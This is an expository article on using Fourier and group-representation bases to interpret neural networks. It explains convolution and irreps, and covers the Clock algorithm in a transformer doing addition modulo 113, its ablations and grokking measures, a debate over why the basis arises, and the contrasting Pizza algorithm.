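# Fourier and group-representation bases for interpreting neural networks

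## What a basis is and how a task's symmetry supplies one

Fourier and group-representation bases are coordinate systems for describing the numbers inside a neural network. These numbers are the weights, which training adjusts, and the activations, which the network computes on the way from an input to an answer. Neither are labeled with what they mean, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computation a trained network performs, must first choose which patterns to split them into. For most networks, nobody knows which patterns to use. For a few small networks that do arithmetic, the mathematics of the task suggests an answer, although researchers have sometimes noticed this only afterwards. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds numbers modulo 113 and whose weights consist largely of sines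 and cosines.

Statisticians applied the same idea to data much earlier. In *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*, Diaconis (1989) studied an election in which 5,738 people ranked five candidates. He used group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to split the votes into components. These components came from the ways of reordering five candidates, so different votes would have changed the size of each component but not the list of components.

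### Dense in one basis, sparse in another

A basis is a set of elementary patterns that can be combined to make every vector in exactly one way. For example, a vector might be a list of 113 numbers, one for each *x* from 0 to 112. The obvious basis for such lists has 113 patterns, each with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so a list's coordinates are just its entries. The Fourier basis also has 113 patterns: a constant, plus the cosine and sine of 2πkx/113 for each whole-number frequency *k* from 1 to 56. The list cos(2π·5x/113) is dense in the obvious basis, because all 113 entries are non-zero, and no single entry is informative. In the Fourier basis it has only one non-zero coordinate. A list with a 1 at position 7 and 0 everywhere else has one non-zero coordinate in the obvious basis and 113 in the Fourier basis.

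This trade-off applies to every non-zero list. The uncertainty principle for finite commutative groups says that the number of non-zero entries of a function times the number of its non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least the size of the group. Tao's *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order* proves a stronger bound for addition modulo a prime *p*: the two counts add up to at least *p* + 1. (Tao counts complex exponentials, of which a cosine contains two.) With *p* = 113, a function with five non-zero entries needs at least 109 exponentials. An analyst will therefore miss a clean wave by inspecting weights only one entry at a time, or a clean spike by looking only at frequencies.

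An analyst cannot justify a basis by trying different ones until a vector looks sparse, because every vector is sparse in some basis, such as one whose first pattern is the vector itself and whose other patterns are arbitrary. Sparsity only counts as evidence when one basis, chosen on other grounds, makes many vectors sparse at once. So the analyst has to decide what form the parts may take before looking for them. Automated methods have this decision built in. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions chosen from a large set. Two common designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others, and a third assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. On synthetic data and on real activations, the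 designs systematically missed concepts that broke their assumptions.

A theory-derived basis is computed from the structure of the task without looking at the trained network, while a data-derived basis is fitted to the network's activations. If a theory-derived basis is wrong, the weights will be as dense in it as in any other basis, so it provides a fair test of the theory. Fitting a basis to activations always produces some directions, and which ones it produces depends on the data. (A sparse autoencoder usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so it is not technically a basis.) In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured this dependence in two large models that turn text into vectors. They fitted directions to five different collections of text and counted how many each pair of collections shared. For principal components, the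 directions along which activations vary most, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%. For sparse autoencoders it was 26–59%, which Peng and colleagues count as support for the view that such directions are real units of the model, although even at 59% about two directions in five had no match.

### One-hot inputs turn weights into functions

Fourier analysis applies to functions, so using it on a network's weights requires treating the weights as functions. The way these networks receive their inputs makes this possible. Suppose the task is to take two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1 and return their sum modulo *p*, as on a clock with *p* hours. The network receives *a* as a one-hot encoding, a vector of *p* entries with a 1 in position *a* and zeros elsewhere. This encoding doesn't show that 5 is larger than 4 or next to it.

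Multiplying such a vector by a weight vector *w* leaves only the entry *w*(*a*), because every other term is zero. The first layer is therefore a lookup table, and each of its weight vectors is a function that assigns a number to every possible input. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) apply this to their network's embedding matrix, which has one column for each input symbol. That column is the symbol's embedding, the vector the network has learned for it. Researchers usually study the columns, but Stander and colleagues study the rows, treating each as a function on the set of inputs. The same approach works for any matrix whose rows or columns correspond to symbols, including the matrix of the last layer, which produces the logits, the scores for the possible answers.

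The ordinary order of the numbers therefore plays no role. If someone shuffled the names of all the symbols, in questions and answers alike, the network would face the same problem, so any structure it learns has to come from the addition table.

### Modular addition as a convolution

Write δ(t − a) for the function of *t* that equals 1 when *t* = *a* modulo *p* and 0 otherwise. This is the one-hot encoding of *a*, and the correct answer is the function δ(t − a − b). The operation that leads from the two inputs to the answer has a name. The convolution of two functions on the numbers modulo *p* is

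(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(s) g(t − s),

with the subtraction done modulo *p*. Put in the two spikes, f(s) = δ(s − a) and g(s) = δ(s − b). Only the term with *s* = *a* survives, and it equals 1 exactly when t − a = b. The result is a single spike at *a* + *b*. With one-hot inputs, adding modulo *p* and convolving are the same thing.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a function as a list of coefficients, one for each frequency *k* from 0 to *p* − 1:

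f̂(k) = Σₜ f(t) e^(−2πikt/p).

To see what it does to a convolution, insert the definition and substitute t = s + u. For each fixed *s*, as *t* runs once through all the numbers modulo *p*, so does *u*. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the double sum comes apart:

Σₜ Σₛ f(s) g(t − s) e^(−2πikt/p) = [Σₛ f(s) e^(−2πiks/p)] · [Σᵤ g(u) e^(−2πiku/p)] = f̂(k) ĝ(k).

Each entry of the answer in the one-hot basis is a sum of *p* products of input entries, whereas each Fourier coefficient of the answer is a single product of the two input coefficients at the same frequency. For the two spikes, at a and b, this product is e^(−2πika/p) · e^(−2πikb/p) = e^(−2πik(a+b)/p). With ω = 2πk/p, the real part gives the angle-addition formula cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb, and the imaginary part gives the corresponding formula for sine.

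Up to scale and order, the Fourier basis is the only basis that turns all circular convolutions into entry-by-entry multiplication. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) shows this by deriving the basis from the shift that moves all entries one step round the circle, which commutes with every circular convolution. If the shift only rescales a pattern w, then w(t + 1) = λ w(t) for some number λ. After *p* steps the pattern is back where it began, so λ to the power *p* must equal 1. Exactly *p* different numbers satisfy this, and their patterns are the complex exponentials. Because these numbers are all different, every operation that commutes with the shift also only rescales each of these patterns.

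This makes the Fourier basis the natural candidate, but it does not prove that training will find it. Ordinary addition, without the wrap-around, is also a convolution of spikes, yet a network can do it more easily by converting each one-hot vector to a magnitude and adding the magnitudes. With the wrap-around, that method needs an extra step, subtracting *p* whenever the sum reaches *p*. Waves on a circle do not need this step because they already repeat every *p*.

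### Groups, representations and irreps

The proof used few properties of numbers, and the same argument works for any group. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The numbers modulo *p* under addition form a group, called the cyclic group, with 0 as the identity. The six ways of permuting three objects form another. If the objects are at the corners A, B and C of a triangle, exchanging the contents of A and B, and then of B and C, moves the object at A to C. Doing the two exchanges in the opposite order moves it to B. This group is therefore non-commutative, meaning that the result can depend on the order of the operations.

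A representation (unrelated to the machine learning term) is a rule ρ that assigns an invertible matrix to each group element so that matrix multiplication matches the group operation, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For the cyclic group, each frequency *k* gives a representation that assigns to *a* the rotation of the plane through the angle θ = 2πka/p, whose matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Applying the rotation for *a* and then the one for *b* gives the rotation for *a* + *b*, as the definition requires. The entries of these matrices are the sines and cosines of the Fourier basis.

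Some representations are made up of smaller ones. Stander and colleagues use the six permutations of three objects as their example. The most obvious matrices for these permutations are the 3×3 matrices that reorder the coordinates of a vector. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the representation splits into a one-dimensional part along that vector and a two-dimensional part. An irreducible representation, or irrep, has no such smaller part, meaning that the only subspaces all its matrices map into themselves are zero and the whole space.

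The group of six permutations of a triangle's corners has three irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to those made from an odd number. The third assigns to each permutation the 2×2 matrix of the rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. Larger matrices are needed to distinguish *gh* from *hg* because numbers commute, so a one-dimensional irrep assigns both products the same value even when they differ.

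The character of a representation is the function that takes each group element to the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotation through θ, the character is 2 cos θ, which is largest at θ = 0. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) relies on the more general fact that the character of a real representation never exceeds the representation's dimension, and equals it only where the matrix is the identity. A character can therefore act as a detector for the identity element.

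Over the complex numbers, the squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the size of the group. For the permutations of three objects this gives 1² + 1² + 2² = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The squares appear because a *d*×*d* matrix has *d*² entries, and each entry is a function on the group. All the entries of all the irreps together form a basis for the functions on the group. With the corners at angles 0°, 120° and 240°, and 0.87 standing for half the square root of three, the six basis functions are the columns of this table:

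| Permutation | Trivial | Sign | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave all in place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A→B→C→A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| A→C→B→A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| exchange B and C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| exchange A and B | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| exchange A and C | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

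Any two columns are orthogonal: multiply them row by row, add up, and the total is zero.

For the cyclic group, the squares rule holds only with complex irreps, as Chughtai and colleagues also warn. Over the complex numbers, each plane rotation splits into two one-dimensional irreps. Addition modulo 113 then has 113 one-dimensional irreps, one for each frequency, and their squares add up to 113. Over the real numbers, it has the trivial irrep and 56 two-dimensional rotations, and the squares add up to 225. This total is too large because the four entries of each rotation matrix contain only two different functions, a cosine and a sine. Counting functions instead gives 1 + 2·56 = 113. The rule works over the real numbers for permutation groups, because all their irreps can be written with real entries.

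### The group Fourier transform

The group Fourier transform is the change of basis that sorts a function on any finite group into parts belonging to its irreps. The coefficient of *f* at an irrep ρ is

f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g) ρ(g), summed over all group elements g.

This is a number when ρ is one-dimensional and a matrix otherwise. For the cyclic group, with ρ(t) = e^(−2πikt/p), it is the discrete Fourier transform again. The way back, with |G| for the size of the group and d(ρ) for the dimension of ρ, is

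f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d(ρ) · tr[f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹)], summed over all irreps ρ.

Convolution also generalises to groups, as (f ∗ h)(g) = Σₛ f(s) h(s⁻¹g), and takes the spikes at two group elements to the spike at their product. The earlier proof still works if we replace t = s + u with g = su, and the rule for exponentials with ρ(su) = ρ(s)ρ(u). It shows that the transform of f ∗ h at ρ is the matrix product f̂(ρ) ĥ(ρ). As Bamieh explains, no single basis can reduce a family of non-commuting operations to separate scalar multiplications; the best available is a set of separate blocks. For the six permutations, two blocks multiply as plain numbers and one as 2×2 matrices.

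One-hot inputs don't favour any of the blocks. A spike at *g* has the coefficient ρ(g) at every irrep, and with the usual choice of axes this matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also observes, in its analysis of training, that under one-hot encoding the coefficients at all irreps have the same strength, measured by the most each can stretch a vector. If a trained network's weights concentrate on a few irreps, that concentration was not already present in the input data.

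Concentration can be measured by variance explained, the share of a set of numbers' variation (measured as squared distance from the mean) that lies in a given subspace. The irreps' subspaces are orthogonal and together fill the whole space, so their shares add up to 100%. A high share still has to be compared with a baseline, because Chughtai and colleagues point out that in an untrained network with random weights, an irrep of dimension *d* already accounts for about *d*²/|G| of the variance. For one frequency modulo 113, the corresponding figure is 2 in 113, or under 2%, so a large share there is striking. For the triangle irrep of the six permutations, it is two thirds, so a share of 70% would be almost no evidence of concentration.

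Variance explained also does not show that the network uses what the analyst has found. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing a component and checking whether performance suffers. The two measures can disagree badly. In a network that Chughtai and colleagues trained to compose permutations of five objects, patterns depending on only one of the two inputs made up about 77% of the variance in the main cluster of hidden-layer neurons, yet removing them did not hurt performance. Patterns depending on the product of the inputs made up only 11%, but removing them ruined the network's answers.

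Many networks in this literature also show grokking, a sudden success on unseen examples long after the network has memorised its training examples. The permutation network just described memorised its training pairs within about 2,000 passes through the data, but its error on the other pairs fell sharply only after about 87,000. Grokked networks are convenient to study because they have often replaced memorised answers with a clean general method.

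### What the theory fixes and what it leaves open

Once the analyst has specified the group and matched its elements to the input symbols, each irrep determines one subspace of functions, regardless of the axes used to write its matrices. Changing the axes replaces every ρ(g) with Tρ(g)T⁻¹ for some invertible matrix *T*. The coefficient f̂(ρ) changes in the same way, so each *T* cancels with a *T*⁻¹ inside the trace of the inversion formula. The part of a weight vector that belongs to a given irrep is therefore the same for any choice of axes.

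Analysts can choose different axes inside a subspace of more than one dimension. For a frequency modulo *p*, the pair cos ωx and sin ωx is no better than cos(ωx + φ) and sin(ωx + φ) for any angle φ. For the six permutations, turning the triangle on the page changes the last four columns of the table but not the first two. Chughtai and colleagues could read the sign irrep directly from the weights and activations, but they generally had to change axes first for higher-dimensional irreps. A statement such as "this neuron computes the cosine" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of zero.

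The task also leaves open which irreps a network uses. Some cannot solve it alone. The sign, for example, is the same for every even permutation, so it cannot tell them apart. Usually, though, many irreps would work. When *p* is prime, every frequency except zero gives each of the *p* answers its own rotation, so modulo 113 there are 56 candidates, and any one of them would be enough in principle. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the permutations of five objects, changing only the random seed, and the networks learned different sets of irreps, and different numbers of them.

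The basis also doesn't determine how a network combines the parts. The convolution rule requires multiplication, but a typical hidden layer can only add its inputs and set negative totals to zero, so the network has to produce the products indirectly or reach the answer without them. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same task, and both found weights concentrated on a few irreps. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies representation matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts permutations into cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. The concentration is consistent with both accounts, because functions that are constant on cosets can also be concentrated on a few irreps. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that keep one particular object in place form a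 subgroup. The function that marks membership in this subgroup lies entirely within a single four-dimensional irrep once its mean is subtracted.

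## Addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) analyzes a network trained on addition modulo 113 to find out how it multiplies and which of the 56 possible frequencies it uses.

The network is a one-layer transformer. It takes three symbols as input, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then bring information about *a* and *b* to the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average over the positions, with weights that depend on the symbols there. The result goes to a hidden layer of 512 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative totals to zero. An unembedding matrix turns their outputs into 113 logits. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by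 exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 addition problems. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights that don't help reduce the error end up near zero. The network soon got all the training problems right, but its accuracy on the others approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking.

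The loss measures error as the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. The trained network's loss on unseen questions is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

### From angles to an answer

Nanda and colleagues call the network's method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock algorithm. It treats each number as an angle, so for a frequency *k*, the input *a* becomes the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix supplies cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Nanda pointed out that this step is easy because a lookup table can store the 113 values of a wave as easily as those of any other function.

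The attention heads and the hidden layer then multiply these values in pairs and combine the products with the angle-sum identities:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

The result is the angle for *a* + *b*, with the wrap-around already included.

To score a possible answer *c*, the network uses a third identity:

cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) · cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) · sin ωc

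This formula also contains products, but cos ω*c* and sin ω*c* are fixed for each possible answer *c*, so the network can store them in its output weights and needs only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113, because rotating forwards by ω*a* and ω*b* and then back by ω*c* returns to the starting angle. The network adds up such scores at several frequencies to get the logit for *c*.

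A smaller modulus makes it possible to check this by hand. Take *p* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, so that the right answer is 7 − 5 = 2. At frequency 1, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. The number 3 has the angle 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and the number 4 has the angle 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first identity gives

(−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81,

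and the second gives

(−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The third identity then gives the scores in the second column of this table. Frequency 2, where each step is 144°, gives the scores in the third column.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
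| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer first, with a score of 1, while the neighboring numbers, 1 and 3, come next at 0.31. At frequency 2, these neighbors are almost opposite the right answer on the circle, so they get the lowest scores. Adding the scores from both frequencies widens the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5.

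A single frequency separates right from wrong answers much less well modulo 113. At any frequency, two wrong answers lie only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and score cos(2π/113) = 0.998. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112. Nanda and colleagues observe that the same answers score −0.990 at frequency 35, which rules them out. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, those off by 16, would score about 2.6.

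The network can also widen the lead by making all its logits larger, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000 if it used one frequency, compared with a factor of about 7 for these five frequencies.

### Where the products come from

An attention head can multiply two quantities that depend on the input, because it weights one by the other. In this network, each head divides its attention between *a* and *b*, and the share that goes to *a* is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. The embeddings are also waves, so weighting them by this share produces terms such as cos ωa · cos ωb. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns at frequency 42, so their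 products largely cancel, and together they amplify the waves from the embedding.

The products for the remaining frequencies, 14, 41 and 42, have to come from the hidden layer. The ReLU of a number *t* is half of *t* plus half of |*t*|, and |*t*| rises on both sides of zero much as *t*² does. Just as the square of *x* + *y* contains the product 2*xy*, the output of a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves contains some of their product, along with other terms that the network has to cancel or ignore.

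Most of the neurons specialise in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation across all questions. The formula is a weighted sum of nine functions: a constant, the sine and cosine of ωa and of ωb, and the four products of one wave in *a* with one in *b*. The 433 neurons form five groups, one for each frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and its weights to the logits consist almost entirely of the sine and cosine of frequency 14.

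The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits has 113 rows, one for each answer, so it could in principle combine the neurons in 113 independent ways. It has a rank of only about ten. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies, and what was left over had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each of the ten patterns picks out one weighted sum of the neurons. The sum that goes with the cosine of frequency 14 is

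44.6 cos ωa · cos ωb − 43.6 sin ωa · sin ωb

plus smaller terms. The angle-sum identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Across the ten sums, a single term in cos ω(a + b) or sin ω(a + b) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The model's final outputs are its logits, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs, or more than 1.4 million in total. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with a weighted sum of the five functions cos ω(a + b − c). With only five adjustable weights, this sum explained 95% of the logits' variance.

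### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) parts of the neurons, at the key frequencies | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
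| keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that the output matrix reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other single frequency did not raise it. Removing all ten key directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, made the network perform worse than random guessing.

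In several rows the loss falls, by up to 77%. The drop is tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero. But it does suggest that the 5% of logit variance outside the five cosines is not a second method that the analysts overlooked, since removing such a method should have raised the loss.

Some of these experiments are possible only because the task is small. To remove a frequency from the logits, the analyst has to compute the logits for all 12,769 questions, arrange them in a grid and apply a Fourier transform to the whole grid. Nanda conceded on AXRP that this is odd and that people could reasonably object to it. The experiments in the last two rows of the table are less open to this objection, because they remove a direction from the neurons' activity, which can be done one question at a time.

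The angle-sum formulas also describe the network only at the inputs it can receive. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) studied the same trained network, which answers all 12,769 questions correctly, by feeding it one key frequency at a time and letting the angles vary continuously instead of in steps of 1/113 of a turn. Adding angles is the same as multiplying complex numbers of length 1, and true complex multiplication rotates and resizes a tiny circle but keeps it a circle. The network typically stretched tiny circles into ellipses about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide. It also mirror-reversed some of them, at 1% of the sampled points for frequency 14 and at 21% for frequency 42. The amount of distortion was almost unrelated to how clearly the right answer outscored the others, so the network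 can apparently be this inexact between its inputs without hurting its performance on the task.

### Other runs, other frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. All four used the same method, but each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda called the choice basically arbitrary. The number of frequencies seems to depend partly on the architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that networks with one hidden layer and no attention learn all of the roughly *p*/2 possible frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer.

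The method also appeared in networks with two layers, with other moduli (53 and 109) and with other amounts of training data. Nanda and colleagues conclude that whenever a network they trained with weight decay generalised, it used some version of this method. The cosine formula fits some networks less well than others. A network trained on 80% of the questions used only frequencies 38 and 41, and the formula explained 64% of the variance in its logits, although its accuracy was above 99.95%.

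The clearest exceptions are networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues measured how unevenly each embedding matrix spreads its strength over the frequencies, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. The networks with weight decay scored 0.55 to 0.80, while those with dropout scored 0.19 to 0.26. Three of the dropout networks were still as accurate as the others, and the cosine formula explained 86–89% of the variance in their logits, so a network can solve the task without a sparse embedding. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout encourages redundancy.

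### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the key-frequency waves in *a* + *b* in the logits. This loss estimates how well the network would do with the Fourier method alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training questions. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect them. A rise in the excluded loss therefore indicates that the network has begun to use the Fourier method even on its training questions.

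These measures divide the main network's training into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training questions. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. From then until about epoch 9,400, the ordinary losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. The Fourier method is forming and taking over from memorisation on the training questions. The loss on unseen questions stays high because the memorised part still adds noise to every answer. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removes most of the memorised part, and the loss on unseen questions suddenly drops.

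So grokking in this network happens well after the general method has begun to form. The phases overlap. The restricted loss keeps falling during the last one, so the Fourier method is still improving while the memorised answers disappear.

The analyst needs the finished network to compute both measures, because only then is it clear which frequencies to keep. In the interview, Nanda acknowledged this as a weakness, along with the lack of any threshold that would predict when grokking will happen. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of the excluded loss that partly avoids the problem, since it requires knowing the Fourier basis but not which frequencies the network will end up using. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result, and it gives broadly similar curves.

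### Noticed first, explained later

The team found the Fourier basis by studying the trained network, rather than by deriving it from the task and then looking for it. The paper's contribution statement credits Tom Lieberum with finding "the surprising periodicity" in the network's internals early in the project. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. He told AXRP that this took a week and a half of staring at them, plus another week or two of refinement, and that the answer was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He had not predicted the algorithm or done anything to steer the network towards it.

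Someone could have predicted the algorithm, though. Nanda also said that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with it independently. According to another account, this researcher started by asking how a transformer could solve the problem. This shows that a person can derive the algorithm from the task without seeing the weights, but not that the researcher had grounds to expect a trained network to use it.

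For the first network, the Fourier basis was a post hoc explanation. The later networks were a fairer test because the basis was already fixed and could have failed on a new random seed or modulus, and it mostly worked. But that success still rests on a pattern the team had already seen once, and some later theory also starts from observed patterns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which tracks the Fourier coefficients of a network's weights through training, cites empirical observations as its reason for using the Fourier transform.

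### Does convolution explain the basis?

Months after the discovery, Spencer Becker-Kahn argued in *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'* that it is misleading to describe the network as receiving two numbers and adding them. With one-hot inputs, the task is a convolution, which makes the Fourier basis the natural choice. Becker-Kahn concluded that this view removes most, perhaps almost all, of the mystery about why the network uses that basis.

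One reader complained that this justification came nine and a half months late, and that predicting an algorithm in advance would be more impressive. Becker-Kahn replied that mathematics often has to start by reacting to what people have already observed, and that predictions come later. The reader accepted this.

Another reader raised a more serious objection. Ordinary addition is also a convolution, so the argument should predict Fourier waves there too. But the reader guessed that a network would learn to add magnitudes instead. The evidence for this guess was weak: a second-hand report about a language model that tracks line length as a magnitude, and a study whose architecture more or less forced the result. Nanda had seen hints of Fourier structure in a small transformer that adds numbers in base 10, but this may not count against the guess, because adding digit by digit is addition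 modulo 10 with a carry.

The objection only requires that magnitudes be a workable alternative, which they are, even if the guess is false. Let *s* = *a* + *b*, and give each possible answer *c* the logit 2*cs* − *c*². This equals *s*² − (*s* − *c*)², and since *s*² is the same for every answer, the highest logit goes to *c* = *s*. For 3 + 4, the answer 7 gets 98 − 49 = 49, while 6 and 8 both get 48. The network only needs to store *a* and *b* as magnitudes, add them, and multiply by fixed weights. It never multiplies one input by another, so in this respect the method is simpler than the Fourier one.

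Becker-Kahn replied that modular and ordinary addition are hard to tell apart. If *a* and *b* never exceed 56, their sum never exceeds 112, so addition modulo 113 gives the same answers as ordinary addition. This supports the objection, because the same input-output table then fits both bases, and the fact that it is a convolution cannot determine the choice between them.

A network can still use magnitudes to add modulo 113, although the wrap-around makes them less convenient. For a whole-number sum *s*, ReLU(*s* − 112) − ReLU(*s* − 113) is 1 when *s* is at least 113 and 0 otherwise. Two of the network's 512 neurons are therefore enough to detect when the sum exceeds 112, and subtracting 113 times their difference from *s* gives the right answer modulo 113.

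The convolution argument therefore lacks a premise about training. In the Fourier basis, the operation is simple in the sense that each frequency can be handled separately. Predicting that a network will use this basis also requires showing that training favours solutions with this property over ones that need fewer neurons or fewer products. Weight decay might explain such a preference, because the magnitude method treats answers near 0 and near 112 very differently and seems to need some large weights, whereas waves treat all 113 numbers alike. But the convolution rule does not establish how large each solution's weights must be or which solution gradient descent reaches.

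## Networks that share the Fourier basis but compute differently

A network that stores numbers as points on a circle needs a way to combine two of them. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, multiplies their sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues described networks that use the same kind of circular embedding but add without multiplying the inputs together, a method they called the Pizza algorithm.

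Zhong and colleagues' two main examples are one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention. The other has attention weights fixed at a constant, so its attention layer can only add the two embeddings with equal weight.

### Reading the sum from a midpoint

The Pizza algorithm starts with the points (cos ωa, sin ωa) and (cos ωb, sin ωb) and takes their average, which is the point halfway between them:

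cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The vector on the right has length 1, and its direction depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre of the circle. If the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum modulo *p* therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, with a different line for each sum.

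Modulo 5, three pairs add up to 2: 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4. At frequency 1, where each step is 72°, their midpoints all lie on the line at 72°, half the angle of the answer 2 (144°), but at very different distances from the centre. In this table, the lead is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score.

| Pair | Midpoint, frequency 1 | Length, frequency 1 | Length, frequency 2 | Lead, frequency 1 | Lead, both |
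|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| 0, 2 | (0.10, 0.29) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| 3, 4 | (−0.25, −0.77) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. This also merges the two ends of the line, because 72° and 252° both double to 144°. Absolute values can do this approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, this formula gives roughly |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b), and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. ReLUs can easily supply the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the Clock algorithm, so the score for a possible answer *c* is

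|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c).

The Clock score is the same without the first factor, so every pair would have the leads in the table's first row.

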